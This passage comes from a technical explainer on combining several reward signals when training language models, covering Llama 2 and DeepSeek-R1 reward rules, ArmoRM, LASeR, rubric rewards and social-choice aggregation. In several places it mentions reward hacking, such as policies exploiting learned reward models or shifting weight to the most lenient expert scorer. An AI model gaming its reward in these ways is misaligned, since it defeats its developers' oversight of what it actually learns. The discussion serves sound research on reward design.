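The assumed correlation $\rho$ determines the size of this set. At $\rho = 1$ the set contains only the proxy, so the policy has no protection from the proxy's mistakes. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the proxy becomes uninformative and the safest choice is to copy the base policy. In the route example, always choosing A is guaranteed to beat the base policy only if $\rho$ is above 0.82.

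Liu, Sun and Zheng note that there is no principled way to choose the best $\rho$. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. The original ORPO experiments used the true reward to choose, which isn't possible when the true reward is unknown. The guarantee can't be used to check whether $\rho$ is right either, because assuming a higher correlation makes the guaranteed return look better for any policy that improves on the proxy.

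Human ratings of the base policy's outputs can provide some evidence before training. If 100 ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Planning with 0.46 would be cautious. Careless ratings usually lower the measured correlation, which also makes the policy more cautious, but raters who share the proxy's bias would raise it.

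The set can include rewards that differ from those of every source, which helps when the sources share an error. Suppose five judges all prefer longer answers, and the base policy's answers are nearly all short. Taking the worst case over the five judges does not stop the policy from writing very long answers. A set based on correlation also contains rewards that penalise very long answers, because such rewards can still agree with the judges about most short ones. This gives the policy a reason to stay near familiar lengths. But the same caution also discourages useful behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, such as an unusual proof, even if every judge is right to reward it.

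## Choosing which source to trust for each task

A program can check the answer to an equation but not the tone of a condolence letter. If sources are reliable on different tasks, the designer can use each one only where it works well, instead of mixing all the scores on every output. The designer can write a fixed rule to choose the source or train a selector to do it.

### Fixed rules in two training recipes

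Meta used a fixed rule for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Its engineers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because they thought that the tension between the two goals might confuse a single model. They also tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. For prompt $x$ and response $y$, the combined score was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a tag or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

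On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. If the rates are similar on prompts without a tag, nearly half of the unsafe responses to those prompts are scored only for helpfulness.

The engineers then converted each score to $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, which turns 0.1 into −2.2 and 0.9 into +2.2, and whitened the results. Whitening a single score normally means shifting and scaling it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They found that this made training more stable and balanced the reward with the KL penalty.

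Some made-up scores show how the rule treats responses to a prompt without a tag:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Helpful but doubtful | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Helpful but unsafe | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Unhelpful and safe | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unhelpful and unsafe | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Above the threshold, extra safety does not raise the score. In the last two rows, a very unhelpful response scores higher if it is also unsafe, because the rule then replaces its helpfulness score with a slightly higher safety score. Taking the lower of the two scores would avoid this, but safety would then affect the scores of many more responses.

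DeepSeek's rule for its reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), depends only on the prompt. In the final stage of training, the sources divided the work like this:

| Prompt | Main reward | Also added |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming or logic | Automatic check of the answer or code | Format, language consistency |
| General request, helpfulness set | Reward model that scores only the final answer | Format, language consistency |
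| General request, safety set | Reward model that scores the reasoning and the answer | Format, language consistency |

The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek added it because the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted this to make the reasoning readable.

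DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning problems when training R1, because its engineers had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. General requests had no automatic check to use instead, so the engineers used preference rewards, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They said that more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. They also tried to keep length from influencing the helpfulness model by making the preferred and rejected responses in its training data similarly long. But those preferences came from V3, another DeepSeek model built on the same base model as R1, so the two may share blind spots.

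Using one main source per prompt works well with GRPO, because a reward model's scale doesn't have to match a verifier's. DeepSeek also adds format and language rewards to the main one, and these still have the scale problems of any weighted sum.

DeepSeek's rule depends on sorting the prompts correctly. The safety model never scores a harmful response to a prompt in the helpfulness set, whereas Meta's rule at least checks every response against the threshold.

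### Selectors that learn from outside evidence

Writing a fixed rule requires knowing in advance which source suits which prompt. A selector can learn this instead, but without outside feedback on which sources are good, it may learn to choose whichever source the policy can satisfy most easily.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, used comparisons as feedback. Their reward model, ArmoRM, gives each response 19 scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network reads the prompt and outputs a weight $g_i(x)$ for each attribute. No weight is negative, and together they sum to one. The final score is

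$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose a detailed response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a cautious one scores 0.5 and 0.9. On a risky prompt, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8, so the cautious response wins by 0.82 to 0.34. On a mathematics prompt, the weights for the same scores might be 0.9 and 0.1, so the detailed response wins by 0.83 to 0.54.

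The subtraction in the formula corrects for length, because most of the attribute scores rise with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues set each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference set of responses. This correction may stop working if a policy learns to write responses much longer than those in the set.

The gate trains on ten sets of comparisons while the rest of the model stays fixed. It learns to give an attribute more weight on a type of prompt if doing so scores the preferred responses above the rejected ones. An attribute doesn't gain weight just because it is easy for the policy to satisfy, though the gate can still learn biases in the comparisons.

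On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The ordinary reward model it was built on scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. ArmoRM did much better than the ordinary model on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult conversations (76.8 against 65.1), but slightly worse on easy conversations. Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test the 19 scores with fixed weights, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the gate. The test also used existing responses, not responses from a policy trained to raise ArmoRM's score.

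A gate that changes its weights makes the reward harder to summarise, because no single list of weights would be accurate for every prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, lets users analyse ArmoRM either by examining its 19 scores separately or by using their plain average as an approximation.

ArmoRM's gate takes only the prompt as input, so a policy can't change the weights by changing its response. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a gate that combines several expert scorers based on the behaviour itself. This gate can distinguish cases that look alike at the start, but a policy could in principle learn behaviour that shifts weight to the most lenient expert.

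The reward that an agent actually earns can also serve as feedback. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts*, considered an agent that has a reward function but learns slowly because the reward rarely arrives. Several advisers each guess how much reward the agent can still earn from state $s$, and some of the guesses $\Phi_i(s)$ are bad. The agent averages them, with a weight $w_i$ for its trust in each adviser, and adds a bonus to its reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

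$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\hat\Phi(s') - \hat\Phi(s), \qquad \hat\Phi(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(s)$$

The agent receives a bonus when it moves to a state that the advisers rate more highly and loses that bonus when it moves back, so it gains nothing by going in circles. A bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged even if every adviser is wrong, so bad advice can only slow learning.

After each episode, the agent uses an approximation to Bayes' rule to put more trust in the advisers whose predictions were closer to the returns it observed. Suppose two advisers start with equal trust and predict returns of 10 and 4. If the agent observes a return of 9 and the assumed standard deviation is 3, its trust in the first adviser rises from 50% to about 60%. Gimelfarb and colleagues report that combining advisers this way sped up learning in a grid world and a pole-balancing task.

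The method relies on the agent's main reward being correct. If that reward overvalues some behaviour, advisers that also overvalue it gain trust. Early returns can also mislead, because an unskilled agent earns little even in a state that a good adviser rightly rates highly.

### Selectors that use the training itself as feedback

*Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence* (Brys, Nowé and colleagues, 2014) describes an agent that chooses which signal to follow without outside evidence about the signals. The agent learns a separate estimate of each action's long-run value for every reward signal and tracks how uncertain the estimates are. In each state, it follows the signal whose value estimates differ most clearly between actions, according to a statistical test. The test compares differences with their spread, so doubling the size of a signal doesn't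 change the choice and the designer doesn't need to choose weights.

They tested this on traffic lights at four simulated junctions, with one signal for average delay and another for throughput, the number of cars getting through. The delay measure, summed over the whole learning period and averaged over 100 runs, was 20,927 with selection, 21,154 with a weighted sum and 21,747 with the delay signal alone. The weighted sum needed tuned weights of 0.04 and 0.96 to come this close. By the end of training, all three methods had an average delay of about 39 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for the throughput signal alone.

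Brys and colleagues designed the method for signals that all lead to nearly the same best policy, so the agent can safely follow the signal whose estimates most clearly separate the actions. Without that assumption, clear separation is a poor reason to trust a signal. Suppose the estimated values of two actions are 5 and 4 under one signal, with a standard deviation of 2 for each, and 1 and 2 under another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. The agent follows the second signal, even if it ranks the actions wrongly.

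A more recent method selects among reward models for language models. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find out which slot machine pays best while still playing. LASeR handles prompts in batches of 16:

1. It averages the language model's internal representations of the prompts to get a vector $c$.
2. For each reward model $k$, it predicts a payoff $c^\top\hat\theta_k$ and adds a bonus $\alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}$, which is larger if it has rarely tried that model on similar prompts. It chooses the reward model with the highest total.
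3. The language model writes 30 responses to each prompt, and the chosen reward model ranks them to produce pairs of better and worse responses.
4. The language model trains on the pairs. LASeR records a high payoff if the training loss is low, and updates its predictions.

Nguyen and colleagues gave LASeR four reward models with 7 billion parameters each and used it to train Llama-3-8B. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of reasoning questions:

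| How the reward models were used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean of all four scores | 73.7% |
| Random choice for each batch | 74.7% |
| The one with the best overall leaderboard score | 74.9% |
| The one that turned out best in these tests | 75.1% |
| All four, keeping the pairs they agreed on most | 75.4% |
| LASeR | 76.3% |

Training with LASeR took half as long as training on the mean of all four scores. LASeR also did 2.7 points better, but the comparison favours it because the raw scores of different reward models aren't on a common scale. LASeR beat the agreement method, which uses only rankings, by 0.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds and found that LASeR stayed ahead on all three question sets, though only narrowly on one.

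LASeR's feedback measures how easily the language model learns to favour the responses that the reward model ranked higher. This is a sensible defence against noise, since random rankings are hard to learn. When Nguyen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the scores, accuracy fell by 0.55 points with LASeR and by 1.6 points when the reward models were used in a fixed sequence.

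A consistent bias has the opposite effect, because it is easy to learn. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ measures how strongly the model has come to favour the higher-ranked response. If training on careful judgements of correctness reaches $m = 0.5$ and training on a preference for long responses reaches $m = 2$, the losses are 0.47 and 0.13, so LASeR would choose the reward model that rewards long responses. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the selector may favour a reward model without good reason if it comes from the same language model that writes the responses.

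This failure did not appear in LASeR's tests. LASeR used the reward model that was strong at reasoning for about half of the mathematics prompts and used two others more often for creative writing, consistent with the models' performance on labelled comparisons. Outside feedback led to worse results. Accuracy fell to 73.9% when the payoff depended on whether the preferred responses had correct answers, possibly because correctness does not distinguish between two responses that are both right or both wrong. Accuracy was 74.6% when a classifier trained on labelled comparisons chose the reward model. The classifier had fewer than 3,000 labelled examples, and its labels favoured reward models that gave large score differences.

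Nguyen and colleagues also trained a selector on ordinary chat prompts, froze it, and used it for the reasoning questions. Accuracy was 76.2%, almost the same as with a selector that kept learning. A designer could therefore check a selector against human judgements before using it, then freeze it so that it can't drift toward an easy source during training. This still requires at least one good reward model for each type of prompt.

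### Rubrics: different criteria for each prompt

Instead of choosing among reward models, a designer can change what a judge looks for by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria often written for a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, averaging 7.5 criteria per question. The paper compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward.

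In the first, a judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, giving $c_j = 1$ if it does and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A verifier is a special case of a rubric, with only one criterion. The rubric weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

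One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient needs. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except recommending the safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A response that gives the safe dose but leaves out the written calculation, the patient's measurements and an optional remark scores only 0.68. Under the instructions for writing the medical rubrics, a response is invalid if it misses an essential point, but a weighted sum lets minor points make up for the omission. A judge giving an overall rating could treat the wrong dose as decisive, though nobody can see exactly how it weighs the criteria. A gate on the essential criteria would make that priority explicit.

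Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method and found that the overall rating gave the strongest results. They describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret and control. Compared with training with a judge that had no rubric, the overall rating produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the HealthBench gain may reflect the judge's biases. The science questions are multiple choice, so the smaller gain there is better evidence.

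A further test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts compared different sources for the rubric. The last three rows all use the overall rating:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric that a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

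A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as giving the judge the reference answer directly. Combining the two worked better, so a rubric's value depends partly on the information used to write it. If the rubric's author leaves out an important risk, the judge may overlook it in every response.

The importance labels didn't seem to help. The trained model scored 37.2% with all the criteria and their labels, 38.8% without the labels, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. The setup with all the criteria appears to be the same one that scored 35.9% in the previous test, so a difference of one or two points may be chance. Rubrics helped the smallest judge most. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, a rubric raised the trained model's score on another medical test from 22.0% to 26.7%, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge the score hardly changed.

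The weighted sum also needs more verdicts than the overall rating. For 16 responses to a prompt, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt, it needs 120 verdicts instead of 16. But it can distinguish responses that would all get an overall rating of 7. With GRPO this isn't always an advantage, because the normalization can enlarge a small difference on an optional criterion.

Rubrics can also replace preference-based reward models in a recipe like DeepSeek's. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used verifiers for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found the mixture better than either alone. The survey also covers rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning steps even when the final answer is right. There, the verifier and the rubric score the same response, so the designer must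 again decide how much a bad step should count against a correct answer.

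## Sources that speak for people who disagree

Suppose two people rate the same blunt answer to a medical question. One wants plain facts and gives it 9 out of 10, while the other wants a gentler tone and gives it 3. If both scores correctly reflect what each person wants, averaging them removes no error. A designer who uses the mean, 6, resolves the disagreement by giving both people's preferences equal weight, even if the designer didn't intend to make that decision.

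### Telling disagreement from error

The designer may not be able to tell from the scores alone which problem they have. Suppose half of a group picks answer A and half picks answer B. Everyone may be indifferent and choosing at random, or there may be two camps with strong, opposite preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys proofs that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases.

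Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split into opposing camps. Indifferent people repeat their choice only half the time. If each camp prefers its answer by 3 points, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that people repeat their choice 91% of the time. Under some assumptions about the population, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people it contains and how common each type is. Asking for the best of three responses also helps, and the time people take to choose can indicate how strongly they feel.

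Consistent answers don't prove that a rater is right, because a rater who misunderstands the instructions may repeat the same mistake every time. To detect this, the designer must either check the answers against a known fact or explain the misunderstanding and see whether the rater's choice changes.

### What Harsanyi's theorem establishes

If the disagreement is real, the designer needs a rule for combining people's wishes. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known argument for a weighted sum. His theorem concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend on chance, and it has three premises:

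1. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of rational choice. Person $i$ then has a utility function $u_i$ and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.
2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms, so the group has a utility function $U$.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

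It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

$$U = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

An example shows why other rules fail. Suppose a prize worth 1 can go to either of two people, and the group judges each option by the lower of their expected utilities. Giving the prize to either person scores 0, but tossing a coin for it scores 0.5. This breaks the axioms, which require a lottery between two equally good options to be as good as either one. The group could instead take the lower utility in each outcome and then average, so that the coin toss scores 0. This rule violates Pareto indifference, because a sure gift worth 0.5 to each person scores 0.5, even though both people are indifferent between the gift and the toss. Someone who thinks a coin toss is fairer than choosing a winner can reject the second premise.

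The theorem doesn't determine the weights or give a way to compare one person's scale with another's. Someone's utilities still describe the same preferences after being multiplied by 10, and dividing that person's weight by 10 then leaves the group's choices unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a unit for each person's utilities.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had only found a way to represent preferences, and that this had little ethical significance. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by assuming an independent utilitarian ranking, which uses the sum of people's utilities to rank options that involve no risk. They show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must follow a weighted version of that sum, with weights that may be unequal. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark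 debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi against the related objection that he never connected these utilities to people's well-being.

### Comparing scales between people

Suppose ten people must share one answer. Six prefer A to B by 1 point, and four prefer B to A by 10. If a point means the same to everyone, B wins by 40 points to 6.

If the designer doesn't know what a point means to each person, they can standardize everyone's scores to the same variance, as GDPO does for separate rewards. With only two options, this makes every preference equally strong, so the result is a majority vote and A wins. Standardizing gives people a similar say and prevents anyone from gaining influence by habitually using larger numbers, which was Shelton's worry about the residents with dials. But it also counts a person who hardly cares as much as a person with a great deal at stake.

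Standardizing also makes the result depend on which answers are on the list. Suppose everyone scores their less preferred answer 0, and we add an answer C that everyone scores −10. After standardizing, each of the six prefers A by 0.20 and each of the four prefers B by 1.22. B now wins by 4.9 to 1.2, although nobody wants C. Adding C gives the designer a common reference point for comparing people's scores, but the comparison is fair only if C really is equally bad for everyone.

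### What pooled comparisons teach a reward model

Ordinary preference training puts everyone's comparisons into one dataset. If the ten people always choose the answer they prefer, 60% of the comparisons favour A. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 points, however strongly the minority prefers B. If A and B were equally likely before training and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the trained policy produces A 58 times as often as B.

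If people's choices are noisy, the comparisons contain some of the missing information about how strong their preferences are. If each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the six pick A only 73% of the time and the four almost never pick it. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, so B gets the higher reward. But A would also win 44% if the four preferred B by 5 points instead of 10.

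*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more practical example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons of answers. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most customers and badly harms those who need the money.

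They prove that such training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score that measures how often an option beats a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. At the best fit without regularization, the predicted win rate of each response $y$ equals its observed win rate:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

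Here $z$ is a randomly chosen response. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters that shows how much depends on the voting rule:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
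|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda count elects C, which wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, compared with 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs elects B. The majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), and ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority, A over B, which leaves B unbeaten.

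Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the nine B supporters pretend to like C least, C drops to 23 wins and A rises to 22, so B comes first.

Near-copies of a response can also change the winner. Suppose there is a paraphrase of C that wins half its comparisons with the original and has the same record against A and B. B's win rate then rises to 53.6% and C's falls to 52.9%, because B's record against C now counts twice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the designer must decide how to measure closeness. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most related work treats responses as items with no distances between them.

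Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if differences between people act like noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. But in general no method can recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less influence than average utility does. This hurts the low-income students, but it can also protect everyone else from a small group with extreme demands.

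### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, a network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training fits these probabilities to the comparisons. A wide distribution indicates that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects how people judge the response.

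In the test dataset, raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and the model was not told which was which. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data, so the method detected the conflict between the two criteria.

They then measured how often reward models preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat safety training. The last two rows of the table use another version of the method, which assigns a probability to each of several possible scores:

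| Reward model | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution of scores for each response made results worse until Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by a very low score from that distribution. Ranking this way applies the harsher standard, which is sensible for dangerous requests but would let a small group block harmless answers it dislikes. The method also can't separate disagreement from error, because careless ratings widen the distribution too. The researchers didn't train a policy on the scores, so their tests don't show how the method performs under optimization.

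### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

To protect minorities, a designer can learn a reward for each group and maximise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, as in other worst-case training, with the usual KL penalty.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward model for each group of people without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each update raises the reward of the group that currently has the lowest average.

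They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter language model and three pairs of opposed preferences, using GPT-4 to play the users. With a single reward model, accuracy on the second group's comparisons fell from 70% to 42% as the ratio of users went from 1:1 to 10:1. The next table shows how often the trained policies beat the original model, averaged over the three pairs:

| Training | First group | Second group |
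|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 10:1 ratio | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Single reward, 1:1 ratio | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its rewards from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 ratio. In that comparison, the second group gains about 4 points, which could be chance with 50 test prompts. When a group is small, its reward model also has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority significantly worse as the minority's share of the data shrank.

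The objective itself can produce odd results. In the example with ten people, suppose each person's less preferred answer is worth 0 and there is no KL penalty. The policy that does best by the worst-off group then gives A 91% of the time, and both groups get 0.91 on average. The minority gets its preferred answer only 9% of the time because it values that answer so highly. As with any worst-case rule, the result also depends on where each group's zero is set, so the designer has to decide what counts as equally badly off.

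### Choosing a rule by its properties

Another approach uses social choice theory, the study of how groups can reach decisions from individual preferences. The designer lists the properties, called axioms, that a fair rule for combining preferences should have, then looks for a rule that satisfies them. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use this theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine the answers.

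No rule has every attractive property. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies all of these conditions:

- The rule turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

Designers usually give up the last condition, as Borda count does. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that ordinary reward learning can violate even unanimity when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. An example similar to the one in their proof has four replies to a question:

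| Reply | Length | Friendliness | Value to 75% of people | Value to 25% | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Curt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curt, revised | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Everyone prefers the revised curt reply to the original, the larger group because it is friendlier and the smaller group because it is shorter. But the reward model has only one weight for each feature, and it must also fit the comparisons with the longer replies. The best-fitting weights are 0.56 for length and 0.28 for friendliness, so the revised reply scores lower than the original. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends the result to richer kinds of reward function.

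Ge and colleagues propose a different rule. Among the responses that the reward function can rank first, the rule picks the one that beats the most others by majority. It fills the remaining places the same way and never contradicts a unanimous preference. Their work is theoretical, and they don't claim that it outperforms existing training. The rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so it chooses A in the example with ten people. Some developers already do something similar when they replace their raters' split votes with the majority's choice before training.

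*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for learning linear rewards that violate unanimity and majority preferences less often than Bradley-Terry rewards on synthetic and real data. Fewer violations in the reward don't guarantee a fairer policy, because optimization can make the policy choose a response almost every time even if its reward is only slightly higher.

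Other methods assign each response a probability instead of a reward. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no alternative beats on average in a majority comparison. For the 23 voters, it gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward this kind of solution by having policies compete against each other.

Halpern and colleagues report a theoretical advantage of this method. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with utility differences multiplied by $\eta$. When $\eta$ is large, ordinary training without a KL penalty can end up with an average utility of only about $1/\eta$ of the best possible, or less. Maximal lotteries guarantee at least about $2/\eta$ of the best possible, and no rule can guarantee more from one comparison per person. The losses grow with $\eta$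 because people choose their preferred option more consistently, so their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer it. These are worst-case results, so a designer can't use them to estimate how much an ordinary chatbot would gain.

People who disagree don't always need the same answer. A chatbot can be blunt with someone who wants plain facts and gentle with someone who doesn't. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a separate reward for each group or user, but they warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Personalization also can't settle disputes about answers that affect other people, such as instructions for making a weapon.
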